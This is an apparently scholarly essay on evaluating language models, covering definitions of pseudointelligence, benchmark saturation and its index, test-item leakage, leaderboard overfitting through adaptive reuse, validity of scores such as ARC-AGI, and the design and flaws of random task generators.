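### Evaluators too weak to fail anyone

An evaluator that accepts everything has a distinction of zero for every model, so every learner is pseudointelligent with respect to it, even one that always outputs a blank page. An evaluator that tests only 2 + 2 is only slightly more informative.

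Murty and colleagues could reply that a relative definition should give this result. The parity source from pseudorandomness theory is likewise perfect against tests that read 15 of its 16 bits, but nobody considers that a reason to use it. The first principle requires the claim to name its evaluator, so readers can see that the only question is 2 + 2 and judge the claim accordingly.

That reply is right but incomplete. Readers have more work to do than cryptographers, because language-model testing has no standard class of evaluators comparable to the polynomial-time tests. If one evaluator uses 1,000 easy questions and another uses 50 hard ones with some follow-ups, a reader may have no principled way to say which is stronger.

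Testers can partly address this by testing the evaluator on models with known faults, such as a lookup table with a known number of gaps, and reporting how often it rejects them. The experiment with secretly replaced models did much the same thing, and it exposed weaknesses in the judges that a description of them would not have revealed. However, this method covers only the faults that testers thought to plant. Murty and colleagues warn against using their definition as a "rubber stamp", partly because the conditions in which people use a model may not resemble anything in the evaluator class.

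### Turing's test and a rival definition from 2025

Alan Turing proposed in 1950 that a judge converse with either a person or a machine and try to tell which it was. In the terms of the 2023 paper, the person's replies are the capability, the judge is the evaluator, and the machine passes if the judge can barely distinguish its replies from the person's. Murty and colleagues say they had this intuition in mind, but they also require the claim to specify which evaluator the machine faced and which capabilities the claim covers. They let the evaluator learn from samples of the capability beforehand, and they evaluate a learner over many possible training runs, whereas Turing's judge faces one finished machine.

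People still disagree about what passing Turing's test would show. In *Large Language Models and the Turing Test*, Rapaport (2025) describes two groups who believe that language models have passed it. One concludes that the models show signs of intelligence, while the other denies that they are intelligent. The second group can appeal to the Chinese Room argument, in which someone who understands no Chinese holds a conversation in it by following rules for manipulating its symbols. Murty and colleagues study "perceived" intelligence, so pseudointelligence isn't meant to settle this dispute. On their account, a machine that passes has shown only that a particular evaluator couldn't tell it from a human.

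Researchers can study how much a result depends on the evaluator by holding the models fixed and changing the test. *The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* (2025) gave the same models a simple version of the test and an enhanced one. It holds that modern models convincingly pass the traditional forms, but argues from the differences between the two versions that researchers should refine the test instead of abandoning it. Such differences are unsurprising under Definition 3.1, since changing the evaluator changes the number.

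Ng (2025), in *On the Definition of Intelligence*, starts from the same idea of indistinguishability but defines intelligence as the ability, given examples of a concept, to generate more examples of it. If the concept is "conveyances for human transport" and the example is a horse, a car is a good answer.

To make this precise, let *S* be the set of given examples and *S*′ the set of generated ones. Each distinguisher *f* in a family *F* assigns every item a score between 0 and 1. A scoring function *σ* (sigma), such as the average, combines the scores for each set. The generated set is *ε*-intelligent if

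sup | *σ*(scores of *S*) − *σ*(scores of *S*′) | ≤ *ε*,

where "sup", short for supremum, is in effect the largest value over all the distinguishers in *F*. Ng's example is a set of images that ChatGPT generates in the style of the film company Studio Ghibli. If no judge in *F* can separate them from real Ghibli images by more than *ε*, ChatGPT is *ε*-intelligent with respect to that concept.

Like pseudorandomness, this definition covers every test in the class. It can do so because Ng's distinguishers judge finished outputs and don't choose questions. But the family *F* still needs limits. Without them, it could include a distinguisher that gives a score of 1 to exactly the images in *S* and 0 to everything else. Only copies would pass, so a new image would fail however faithful it was to the style. The same problem arose with random sequences. Ng therefore refers to "admissible" distinguishers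 and accepts that someone has to select both the distinguishers and the concept on practical grounds.

Ng also differs from Murty and colleagues on learning. A model whose internal numbers are fixed, and which always gives the same answer to the same question, can't learn, but Ng counts it as intelligent in any domain where its answers are good. Ng also counts systems that rely on memory, if their outputs fit the concept. The complete lookup table for addition would qualify, regardless of the 138,000 examples behind it. Ng describes learning in terms of how the gap between *S* and *S*′ changes over time. Ng gives the shopkeeper a definition of intelligence that applies directly to finished models, but it omits *m*, the only quantity that separated memorizing sums from learning to add.

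Ng is clearer than the 2023 paper about the evaluator's precision. If judges can't reliably settle whether something belongs to the concept to within 5%, they can't verify that a model is within 1%. Ng gives a related reason to think Turing's test works best for machines at or below the human level. The test uses people as both the standard and the measuring instrument, and above that level they may be inadequate as either.

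### What researchers have proved and tried since

The 2023 paper contains no bounds and no experiments. Murty and colleagues leave even the basic mathematical question to future work: how many samples the evaluator needs when the model has a given number. The paper gives researchers a way to state claims, but no evidence that this leads to better evaluation.

Cao and Vempala have since proved a theorem of the stronger kind, covering every test up to a given size. Their ideal is the distribution that the training documents come from. Each test, called a distinguisher, receives the opening of a real document and the next *k* tokens (words or pieces of words), which come from either the document or the model. The theorem concerns recurrent neural networks, an older design than the one behind most current language models. It shows that training such networks only to predict the next token as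 well as possible, without knowing what the distinguishers are, is enough. With probability at least 0.9, no distinguisher up to the given size has an advantage above *ε* against the resulting model.

The proof turns a successful test into a better predictor, much as Yao's did for pseudorandom generators. Suppose some distinguisher has an advantage of *α*. A slightly larger network can include a copy of it and assign lower probability to the continuations it flags. This lowers the average prediction error, measured as log loss, by at least *α*²/4*k*. So if moving up to the next size of network lowers the best achievable loss by less than *ε*²/4*k*, no distinguisher of the stated size has an advantage above *ε* against the smaller one. The loss starts at a finite value and can't go below zero, so it can drop by that much or more at only a limited number of sizes. A size picked at random from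 a long enough list will probably not be one of them.

The theorem doesn't establish that any real model is pseudointelligent. It assumes that training finds the best network of each size, the running time it allows can grow exponentially with *k*, and Cao and Vempala leave open how many documents the training would need. The theorem also treats the training text as the ideal, including its mistakes, so a model trained on clerks' sums would learn to make errors as often as the clerks do. The distinguishers can use only the openings that the text supplies and can't ask for a particular sum, such as 47 + 86. If the text consisted of random sums, a model that failed on 25 out of 10,000 would therefore give them an advantage of at most 0.0025.

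Paradise's later work has moved away from learned evaluators. Amit and colleagues begin with a student, Bob, who has an answer from a model that scores 90% on algebra benchmarks and wants to know whether this particular answer is right. He couldn't learn that from the fact that an evaluator can barely distinguish the model from real algebraic capability. They train models to supply a proof with each answer, which a hand-written program then checks. (*Neural Interactive Proofs*, another paper from 2024, uses a learned checker.) In their experiment, a small model learned to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers up to 10,000. It was right 99.8% of the time with ordinary training, while the best of their methods produced a right answer and a valid proof for 96.0% of pairs.

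The checking program in that experiment rejects every wrong answer, which no evaluator in the 2023 paper is guaranteed to do. But the method needs a separate model for each capability and works only where someone can write such a program. Amit and colleagues also prove a bound on how many examples one of their training methods needs, but the proof assumes convexity, which they acknowledge does not hold in general for deep networks.

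*On Non-interactive Evaluation of Animal Communication Translators* (Paradise, Gruber and Kalai, 2025) considers a case where nobody can supply samples of the capability. If a program claims to translate whale sounds into English, there are no correct translations to compare its output with. The paper proposes translating an exchange turn by turn and checking how often the English makes more sense in its original order than when shuffled. In tests on human languages with little available data but existing reference translations, this shuffle test correlated highly with a standard evaluation that used those references.

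## The argument against fixed benchmark suites

Murty and colleagues proposed their definition because they thought models had outpaced the usual tests, which are fixed benchmark suites. These are published sets of items that stay the same from one model to the next. The argument against them has four premises: they saturate, their items leak into training data, results become fitted to them through repeated use, and a score on them does not establish the ability people claim it shows. The evidence is much stronger for some of these premises than for others, and parts of the last two apply equally to tests that use new items every time.

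### Saturation in sixty benchmarks

A saturated benchmark can no longer distinguish between the best models. On MATH-500, for example, a set of 500 mathematics problems, five leading models of 2025 scored between 98.2% and 99.2%, a difference of only five problems.

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, looked for this pattern in 60 text-only benchmarks. They started with 61 reports that large developers had published between January 2022 and November 2025, and kept the benchmarks that appeared in at least five reports and had a usable leaderboard (a public table of models and their scores). They then added others, such as multilingual tests, to fill gaps. For each benchmark, they used the scores of the top five models to calculate an index between 0 and 1. A higher index means the five models are harder to separate.

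By this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks had high or very high saturation, meaning an index of 0.7 or more. Fourteen of the 29 were at 0.9 or above.

Older benchmarks were somewhat more saturated. The index was at least 0.7 for 42.9% of benchmarks less than two years old and 54.5% of those more than five years old. This trend was not statistically significant by itself, but when Akhtar and colleagues analysed many properties together, age and the number of test items were the most consistent predictors of saturation. They found no clear link between citations and saturation after accounting for age.

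They suggest that the leading models converge because developers keep optimizing against a fixed target, though they acknowledge that their data can't identify the cause. Another possible explanation is that the older benchmarks are probably easier, since people wrote them to challenge weaker models.

Benchmarks with more items were less saturated, but this result follows partly from how the index is calculated. The index compares the gap between models with the uncertainty in their scores. Scores on a longer test are less uncertain, so the same gap gives a lower index.

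Several features that people expect to protect a benchmark from saturation showed no detectable benefit. Tests with free-form answers were about as saturated as multiple-choice tests. Multilingual tests appeared less saturated than English-only ones, but they were also 16 months newer on average. Tests written by experts did seem less saturated than others of similar age.

Private test sets, whose items the public can't see, did no better than public ones, and this finding has attracted the most interest for test design. But only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. If secrecy made no difference, all four would still have an index below 0.7 about 6% of the time. On a simple count, even that result would have fallen short of the usual 5% standard of evidence. Akhtar and colleagues say they reject the hypothesis that public benchmarks saturate faster, but with so few private ones, it would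 be safer to say that they found no support for it.

They also found no significant difference between the 14 benchmarks with templated questions, such as "What is the capital of …?", and the 46 without. This comparison concerns how the questions are worded, and a published list of templated questions is as fixed as any other. We can therefore learn little from it about what happens when a tester fills the template with new values for every model.

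### How the index works

The count of 29 depends heavily on one setting in the index. Let *s*₁ be the best score, *s*₅ the fifth-best, and *n* the number of items. The calculation first replaces *n* with a smaller "effective" number, *n*^*α*, where *α* is 0.5 by default. A test of 1,000 items therefore counts as one of about 32. Akhtar and colleagues do this because a few benchmarks have hundreds of thousands of items and would otherwise seem almost impossible to saturate. The remaining steps are

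SE = √[ (*s*₁(1 − *s*₁) + *s*₅(1 − *s*₅)) / *n*^*α* ],

*R* = (*s*₁ − *s*₅) / SE,

*S* = exp(−*R*²).

SE is the standard error of the gap between the two scores, *R* is the gap measured in standard errors, and *S* is the index. If the two scores are equal, *R* is 0 and *S* is 1.

Suppose the best model gets 92% on 1,000 items and the fifth-best gets 90%. With the default setting, SE is 7.2 points, *R* is 0.28 and the index is 0.93, which is very high saturation. With the full sample size (*α* = 1), the same models and items give an SE of 1.28 points, an *R* of 1.56 and an index of 0.09, which is low saturation.

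When Akhtar and colleagues changed this setting, *α*, from 0.5 to 1, benchmarks kept nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.92, but only 18.3% stayed in the same band on a five-band scale from "very low" to "very high". Their evidence that some benchmarks are more saturated than others is therefore fairly robust, but the claim that "nearly half of benchmarks are saturated" depends on the particular formula used.

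The bands can also mislead in the other direction. With the full sample size, the gap between 92% and 90% is 1.56 standard errors, less than the 1.96 that a conventional 95% test requires. The test would therefore not separate the two models, even though saturation is low according to the index.

Their treatment of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 difficult questions from many disciplines, has the same problem. The top five models were 11.4 points apart, and the index was 0.22, which counts as low saturation. But the default setting counts the 2,500 questions as 50, which makes the gap only 1.23 standard errors. Under their 95% criterion, these models therefore count as indistinguishable. With all 2,500 questions counted, the gap is nearly nine standard errors.

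The index also leaves out half of Akhtar and colleagues' definition of saturation. They define a saturated benchmark as one where the top models are statistically alike and close to the highest score the benchmark allows. If only the first condition holds, they call the benchmark stagnated. Since they don't know the real ceiling, they use the best observed score instead, so the best model is always at the ceiling. LiveBench, which its makers update regularly to limit contamination, has an index of 0.99, one of the highest values, although its leading models score only about 79%. Akhtar and colleagues describe this as probable stagnation. LiveBench also suggests that regular updates alone don't keep the leading models' scores statistically distinguishable.

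### The unsaturated benchmarks a year later

Akhtar and colleagues name ARC-AGI as a benchmark that remained unsaturated despite long exposure. The researcher François Chollet devised this series of visual puzzles, in which the solver has to work out an unfamiliar rule, and the ARC Prize Foundation runs it. Scores have since risen so fast that the benchmark can no longer be called unsaturated.

In December 2025, the best commercial model that ARC Prize had verified on ARC-AGI-2 scored 37.6%. By 20 November 2026, ARC Prize's *Results* listed OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 95.8% and the fifth-best entry at 93.8%. This 2-point spread gives an index above 0.9 at the default setting on any test of up to 600 puzzles. On ARC-AGI-1, ten entries tie for first place at 98.5%, so the index is exactly 1 at any setting.

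ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, consists of games without instructions, and the score depends on how few actions a player needs. A model's score also depends on the software that connects it to the game. ARC Prize describes two versions of this software in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. In the Standard setup, which is the same for every company's models, a model carries forward only the notes it selects. The Provider Adapter setup also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long conversations.

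*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) gives scores for both setups. With the adapter, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% and Google's Gemini 4 Argon 97.5%. With the Standard setup, they scored 70.3% and 49.8%, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with 81.2%. The test has almost stopped separating the leading models when they use the adapter, but it separates them easily in the Standard setup.

Humanity's Last Exam has more room left and may still be unsaturated. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% on it with tools, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). But one model's score doesn't show how close together the top five are, and scores obtained with tools aren't comparable to scores obtained without them.

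| Benchmark | Model | Score | Test setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | Ten entries | 98.5% | ARC Prize's testing on hidden puzzles |
| ARC-AGI-2 | GPT-6.2 | 95.8% | ARC Prize's testing on hidden puzzles |
| ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 100% | Provider Adapter |
| ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | Standard |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | Standard |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Claude Fable 5.2 | 74.2% | With tools |

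The premise that fixed suites saturate is therefore largely right, and tests that seemed to be exceptions a year ago now support it. But this doesn't show that the tests were flawed, because scores would also have risen if models had become much better at these puzzles.

### Items that leak

Researchers have detected memorized test items in several ways, most directly by getting a model to reproduce them. NLP News' *The Evolving Landscape of LLM Evaluation* reports that models in the Aquila2 and Qwen families repeated examples from the mathematics benchmarks GSM8K and MATH word for word, including some from the test sets. Akhtar and colleagues describe a related experiment by Deng and colleagues (2024), who removed parts of real test questions and asked models to fill the gaps. GPT-4 and Claude did so more accurately than a model plausibly could without having seen the questions.

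Testers can also look for leakage by comparing a model's scores on problems published before and after its training data cut-off. NLP News reports that GPT models did much better on coding problems from before their cut-off. Leakage would explain the gap, but the later problems could also have been harder.

Testing can itself leak a benchmark, because anyone who tests a model on a company's servers has to send the company the questions. Balloccu and colleagues (2024) estimated that about 4.7 million benchmark samples had reached GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

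A more recent case is SWE-bench Verified, in which models fix problems in real software projects. According to Akhtar and colleagues, OpenAI found that scores increasingly depended on whether those projects were in a model's training data, and less on how well the model could program in general. OpenAI also found that many of the tasks models often failed had faulty tests that rejected working solutions.

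Most of this evidence shows that leakage happens, but not how many points it adds. The best measurement is still the drop of up to 8% that Zhang and colleagues found on newly written school problems. An error of that size could easily reverse the order of two similar models, but it could not raise a model that fails at arithmetic to a score of 92%.

The obvious remedy is to keep the items secret. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes its fully private set as "theoretically free from leakage". The annual ARC Prize competition uses such a set for ARC-AGI-2, and the winning solutions can run offline. Faisal reports that the best score there rose from 24.03% in 2025 to 91.25% in 2026. Leaked answers are unlikely to explain so large a rise, since no outsider had seen the puzzles.

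Yet *ARC Prize 2025* also reports new forms of contamination. Developers can train a model on thousands of public puzzles of the same kind, or on imitations of them, which gives the model an advantage on hidden puzzles it has never seen. Akhtar and colleagues similarly argue that secrecy stops helping once the general character of the items is widely known.

Whether practice on ARC puzzles counts as cheating depends on the claim. Practice is a legitimate way for a model to learn to solve other ARC puzzles. But it undermines the claim that the model can work out rules unlike any it has encountered, and testing the model on new puzzles in the same style won't fix that.

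### The best of a hundred equal models

A suite can mislead even if no item leaks. Suppose a company trains 100 models, each of which would get exactly half of all possible questions right, and tests them on 1,000 items. Each score has a standard error of √(0.25/1,000), or about 1.6 points. The highest of 100 independent scores is on average about 2.5 standard errors above the mean, so we should expect the top score to be about 54%.

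The extra four points are luck. Any given model has less than a 1% chance of scoring 54% or more, but there is almost an even chance that at least one of the hundred will. If the company publishes only that model's score, readers will think the model is better than a rival that scored 50%, even though the model's expected score on 1,000 new items is also 50%.

The gain is smaller if the hundred models are variants of one another, because they tend to get the same items right. It is also smaller for longer tests (about 1.3 points with 10,000 items) and for more accurate models (about two points when true accuracy is 92%).

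The winner would still gain about four points if each of the hundred models had its own 1,000 new items, so fixed items don't cause this problem. New items help when someone retests the winner. With a fixed suite, the company can retest it on new items only if it kept some back.

Chatbot Arena, a real leaderboard, is an example of this. Its users put a question to two unnamed models and vote for the better reply, so the questions keep changing. Kearns cites Singh and colleagues (2025), who found that companies' selective reporting of results had still distorted comparisons there.

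Developers also adapt their methods to a benchmark. In *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization*, The Decoder describes a system that Poetiq built for ARC-AGI. The system has a language model write a program for each puzzle, runs and corrects the program, and combines several attempts. When an observer objected that this might not transfer to real applications, Poetiq replied that the solver was specialized but the larger system behind it was meant for general use. Both sides expect a high ARC-AGI score, so the score can't settle their disagreement.

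### How much reuse a test set can bear

A competitor who sees each score before choosing the next submission can inflate their results much more than luck would. Suppose a leaderboard has 1,000 hidden yes-or-no questions and reports exact scores. The competitor submits "yes" to every question, then changes one answer at a time. Each change raises or lowers the score by one item, which reveals the right answer to that question. After about a thousand submissions, the competitor has the whole answer key and can score 100% without reading any of the questions.

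Theorists study this as adaptive data analysis. Someone holds *n* random samples from a population, and an analyst asks a series of questions about the population's averages. On a benchmark, the samples are the items, a question is "How often is this model right?", and the answer is its score. Each answer must be close to the true average for the whole population, including items not in the test.

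The number of questions the holder can answer accurately grows exponentially with *n* if the analyst fixes them all in advance. It falls to about *n*² if each question can depend on earlier answers, and the known methods for reaching even that number add carefully chosen random noise to each answer. With this noise, the trick with the yes-or-no questions no longer works, because the competitor can't tell whether a small change in the score came from the changed answer.

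*Is Randomness Necessary for Adaptive Data Analysis?* (Cohen, Kaplan and colleagues, 2026) proves that an analyst with unlimited computing power can force any holder that answers without randomness into an error of more than 0.1 after a constant times *n* log *n* questions. In the simplest version of the attack, the analyst lists every set of samples the holder might have and works out how the holder would answer with each one. The analyst then picks a question for which any accurate answer rules out a sizeable share of the list. Repeating this soon leaves only the real set. The analyst then asks a final question on which that set badly misrepresents the population.

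They also show that pseudorandomness can protect the holder if the analyst's computing power is limited. The holder takes a few random bits from the samples themselves, stretches them with a pseudorandom generator, and uses the result as noise. Assuming that such generators exist, this restores the limit of about *n*² questions. As in cryptography, the guarantee depends on what the opponent can compute.

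For a test of 1,000 items, the difference between *n* and *n*² is very roughly the difference between a thousand submissions and a million. But these are worst-case results, which assume an analyst who is trying to make the scores wrong. Most developers use the score as a guide to making a better model, which is a much less efficient way to extract an answer key.

Developers have an incentive to raise their benchmark scores, since NLP News remarks that a few points on a well-known benchmark can decide whether a presentation to investors succeeds. They can also usually read the items of a public suite, unlike the analyst in the theorems. NLP News suggests that some overfitting comes from artificial training data that is closer to the test than to what people will ask.

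### From the score to the ability

The premise about validity is the hardest to answer, because it would still apply to a benchmark with no leaks and perfect statistics. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmarks and found that many used convenience sampling or omitted uncertainty estimates. A test maker can fix both faults and still measure something other than the ability the benchmark is named for.

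A low score on ARC-AGI-3 also misled people. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) reports that the company was puzzled by the results of GPT-5.6 Sol. The model had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding open problem in mathematics, but did badly on two-dimensional puzzle games. OpenAI turned on two settings, one that kept the model's reasoning between moves and one that condensed long conversations, and the score tripled. With these settings, GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

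Much of the model's difficulty was in remembering what it had already tried, so concluding from the original score that the model couldn't explore an unfamiliar world would have been wrong, or at least too hasty.

ARC Prize's later tests of GPT-6 Astra separate the two effects more clearly, and show that how the test handled memory affected the score more than how much the model reasoned. In the Standard setup, the model scored 62.7% at maximum reasoning effort and 35.2% with reasoning off. With the adapter, it scored 96.7% even with reasoning off.

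ARC Prize decided to report both scores because the Standard score compares models under identical conditions, while the other shows what a model can do with the features its maker designed for it. This policy is sensible, but it means that "the ARC-AGI-3 score" can refer to either one. ARC Prize also says that a perfect score would not prove general intelligence, partly because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, which much of the real world lacks.

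One reply to the validity problem is to stop relying on single benchmarks. Psychologists, who face a similar problem with questionnaires, ask many questions and use statistics to look for a few underlying traits that explain the pattern of answers. Kearns describes how attempts to do the same for language models went wrong. Larger models do better at almost everything, so the main "ability" that the statistics found was largely a stand-in for size. Computer scientists who predicted scores from size ignored measurement error, and their estimates fitted the particular benchmarks too closely.

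Kearns combined the approaches in a model where size influences a few abilities and those abilities, plus error, produce the scores. When fitted to results from a public leaderboard, the model predicted scores on benchmarks outside the fitted data more accurately than the earlier method based on size. This is evidence that the estimated abilities are more than features of one test. However, a person must still decide what to call the abilities, and benchmarks that all use short, tidy questions would give no information about untidy ones.

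The validity problem also applies to randomly generated tests. If a program generated new word problems for every model, someone would still have to show that solving them amounts to mathematical reasoning. The problem is therefore a reason to doubt claims based on benchmark scores in general, and only indirectly a reason to prefer random items.

### What fixed suites do well

Kearns could do this analysis only because many models had been run on the same tests. That is the main advantage of a fixed suite. If two models answer the same items, a tester can compare them item by item, which is more precise than comparing their totals.

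Suppose the models with 92% and 90% differ on only 60 of the 1,000 items, with the better model right on 40 of these and the other right on 20. Treating the two scores as independent gave a standard error of 1.28 points for the gap, so the two-point difference could easily have been chance. If we use the item-by-item results, the standard error is 0.77 points and the difference is 2.6 standard errors, well beyond the conventional threshold. A tester could get the same precision with new items by giving them to both models, but a comparison with last year's model would require that someone can still run it.

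Fixed items also spread the cost of preparing a test over every model that takes it. Before launching ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize paid about 500 members of the public to play its games, at $115 for each 90-minute session plus $5 for each game completed. Their results gave it a human standard for each level, which it can use for every later model. If it replaced all the games each time it tested a model, it would need new players to find out how hard the new games were. Once a written test has an answer key, marking another model's answers costs almost nothing.

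Some test questions are very hard to produce unless experts write them. A program can generate sums indefinitely, but nobody knows how to write one that generates sound new questions across all the disciplines in Humanity's Last Exam, with answers that experts would accept. Akhtar and colleagues also found that expert-written tests were less saturated than others of similar age, which favours using experts. A tester who insisted on random generation would have to give up many of the questions people most want answered, or replace them with easier ones that a program can check.

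The best evidence that heavy reuse need not ruin a benchmark is the rebuilding of ImageNet, which Freiesleben and Zezulka describe. Researchers had tuned models to the original for years, and the models scored lower on the new photographs but kept their ranking. The original scores overestimated later performance, but they were still a good guide to which model was better, which is what matters to someone choosing between two models.

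The same may not be true of every language benchmark. Image models of that period didn't learn from a large share of the internet, so they had less opportunity to memorize the test. The drops that Zhang and colleagues measured also varied between models, and uneven drops can change the ranking. Still, ImageNet is direct evidence of how years of reuse affected a real benchmark, and it is considerably more encouraging than the worst-case theorems.

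Finally, saturation may be good news. Akhtar and colleagues stress that if a benchmark is valid and the top models converge near its ceiling, the task may be solved. ARC-AGI-1 is a plausible case. *ARC Prize 2025* reports that two people who tried its private puzzles scored 97% and 98%, and ten entries now score 98.5% on hidden puzzles from the same benchmark. We would need a harder test to rank those models, but ARC-AGI-1 did measure their progress until they reached its limit. Whether "solved" applies only to ARC puzzles or to something broader is again a question about validity.

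A benchmark that no longer separates the leading models can still help people choose among the others. ARC-AGI-1 has an index of saturation of 1, but among the models ARC Prize tested in October and November 2026, Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Mini scored 84.5% on it and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL scored 22.7%.

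## How a random family of tasks is built

The usual alternative to a fixed suite is a task generator, a program that turns a random seed, and usually a difficulty setting, into a new test item. *Reasoning Core* (Sileo, Lacombe and Kachler, 2026) describes 50 generators, each of which returns a question, a reference answer, a record of the data behind the question, and a function that scores replies. The same version of a generator produces the same item from the same seed and setting, so an outsider can reproduce a test. All the items that one generator can produce make up its task family.

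In the framework of Murty and colleagues, a generator is a program that defines a capability by determining how often each question comes up and which replies are acceptable. Writing questions by hand takes time, whereas a generator can supply as many fresh samples of the capability as the evaluator has the resources to test the model on.

Developers who can run the generator get the same supply of items. In *ArgGYM*, Deveci, Tan Çalık and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on items from their own generators, and the share of held-out items it solved completely rose from 20.4% to 53.3%. The model also improved on settings that were not in its training, so it may well have learned something useful. But any claim about such a model should include how much practice it had, which is the quantity *m* in the definition of pseudointelligence.

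### 7.2 million versions of one problem

Suppose a tester starts with this problem: "Maria buys 6 boxes of 48 pencils and gives away 17 pencils. How many are left?" To make a template, the tester replaces the name and the three numbers with slots. The generator draws the number of boxes, *a*, from 2 to 9, the number of pencils in a box, *b*, from 10 to 99, and the number given away, *c*, from 1 to 50. It picks the name from a list of 200. The answer is *ab* − *c*, which is 271 in the original problem.

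The number slots have 8, 90 and 50 possible values, which gives 36,000 combinations. With 200 names, the template yields 7.2 million different texts. All of them can be solved the same way, so a program that multiplies the first two numbers it finds and subtracts the third gets every item right without using the rest of the story.

Changing the name shows whether an irrelevant detail affects the model's answer. Changing the numbers makes a memorized answer useless and tests the arithmetic. To test whether the model can work out which operations a story requires, the generator also has to vary the story's structure. For example, it could build each story from five events, each chosen from four types, such as buying more pencils or sharing them equally. That would give 4⁵ = 1,024 sequences of operations. It could also add irrelevant quantities, or give the final number of pencils and ask for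 the starting number.

In rough outline, Sileo and colleagues' word-problem generator builds chains of events and networks of related quantities, some of which the model has to work through backwards. It uses algebra software to keep only problems with a single possible interpretation. *REASONING GYM* (Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues, 2025), a library of more than 100 generators, uses separate parameters for difficulty, structure and style, so a tester can vary only the names or the number format and see whether the score changes.

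### Where the right answers come from

A person solves a template once, with its slots left as variables. *LPDS* (Mondorf, Bell and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from GSM-Symbolic, a set of templates based on GSM8K. A cook peels a certain number of shrimps a minute and sautés them in batches, and the question is how long a given total will take. The answer is right for every seed if the formula is right and the total is divisible by both the peeling rate and the batch size.

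Only 2,096 of the 20,160 combinations of numbers in the printed ranges satisfy both conditions. The total can never be 110 shrimps, and the peeling rate can never be 11 or 13. The conditions ensure that the intermediate results are whole numbers, but they also keep the arithmetic tidy, like that of problems written for competitions that forbid calculators.

Authors make templates harder by widening the number ranges or writing longer solutions. Templates can cover any subject where an expert can write down a fixed method, and Mondorf and colleagues also use sets for finance and engineering. But each template takes an expert's time and usually adds only one line of reasoning.

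Generators of puzzles and algorithmic problems can also produce the line of reasoning. Some start from the answer, for example by choosing *x* = 3 and *y* = 5 and writing equations that these values satisfy. Others draw a problem at random and use a solver to find the answer. In an earlier paper also titled *Reasoning Core*, Lacombe, Quesnel and Sileo (2026) use established theorem provers, planning software and algebra systems as solvers. A single number sets the difficulty by controlling quantities such as the length of a proof or the number of variables.

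How much the tasks vary in structure depends on what the program draws at random. Lacombe and colleagues point out that Reasoning Gym includes puzzles with fixed rules, such as the Tower of Hanoi. Their own planning generator also generates the rules at random, including which actions exist, what each one requires and what it changes, so a model can't pass by having learned the standard method for one famous puzzle.

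These generators mostly test logic, mathematics and code, but they can also test defeasible reasoning, in which new information can defeat a conclusion that was previously justified. Deveci and colleagues generate sets of arguments that attack and defend one another, and preferences that settle some of the conflicts. The model may have to work out which claims stand, or add an argument that overturns one.

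Some generators compute answers by simulating events. In one that Sileo and colleagues describe, characters see some events, miss others and sometimes deceive one another, and the program tracks what each one believes. Another of their generators creates a small game, searches every possible continuation, and keeps only positions with a single best move. *Truly Assessing Fluid Intelligence of Large Language Models through Dynamic Reasoning Evaluation* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses coloured grids. One function draws an input grid, a second applies a hidden rule to it, and the model must infer the rule from examples. The rules range from moving a shape by 1 to 30 cells to imitating gravity, reflection and thermal expansion.

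Authors make a simulated world harder by adding events or applying a rule more times. Such worlds are good for testing whether a model can keep track of a changing situation. But they contain only what the author programmed, so success with "gravity" on a grid is weak evidence that a model understands physics.

Language models can write test items about subjects that nobody has reduced to rules. Murty and colleagues mention two existing methods. In one, a model fills in templates that people wrote. In the other, one model writes questions and another picks out those that target a particular capability. A tester can ask a model for harder questions, but has to try them on models or people to find out whether they are harder. Yang and colleagues object that the accuracy of model-written variations is hard to verify.

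*ReSyn* (2026) avoids part of this problem by having the language model write the generator and the checker as code, so a reviewer can examine one program instead of thousands of separate items. But the code can still be wrong in ways that are hard to notice. In *Formalize, Don't Optimize* (2026), language models translated problems into a formal version for a solver. The researchers examined the problems behind 750 wrong results and attributed 282 of the results mainly to a missing condition. In these cases the solver reported finding the best solution, which was true of the problem it had received.

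### One mistake, many bad items

An error in a generator can spoil a whole family of questions, rather than just one as in a handwritten test. Sileo and colleagues audited two other collections and confirmed serious defects in 13 of the 105 Reasoning Gym tasks and in nine generators from SynLogic, a collection of logic puzzles. One Reasoning Gym scoring function gave full marks to any reply that wasn't blank.

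SynLogic's futoshiki generator usually stored solutions that broke the puzzle's rules. In futoshiki, the player fills a grid with numbers that obey the inequality signs between some of the cells. The generator filled in a correct grid first, then chose each sign at random, regardless of the numbers on either side. Each sign therefore had a one-in-two chance of contradicting the stored solution. With the usual four signs, only 1 in 16 stored solutions obeyed them all.

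Handwritten benchmarks have many errors too. In *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) audited 168 benchmarks and found critical issues in over 25.7% of the tasks. The two audits counted different things, so they don't show which approach is more reliable. With a generator, though, one correction repairs every future item.

Rare faults in a template are easy to miss. The pencil template allows *c* to be larger than *ab*, so in 335 of the 36,000 numerical cases, somebody gives away more pencils than they bought. If the tester reads 50 random items before using the template, there is a 63% chance that none of them has this fault. The program can prevent the fault by checking each draw and drawing again if *c* is larger than *ab*.

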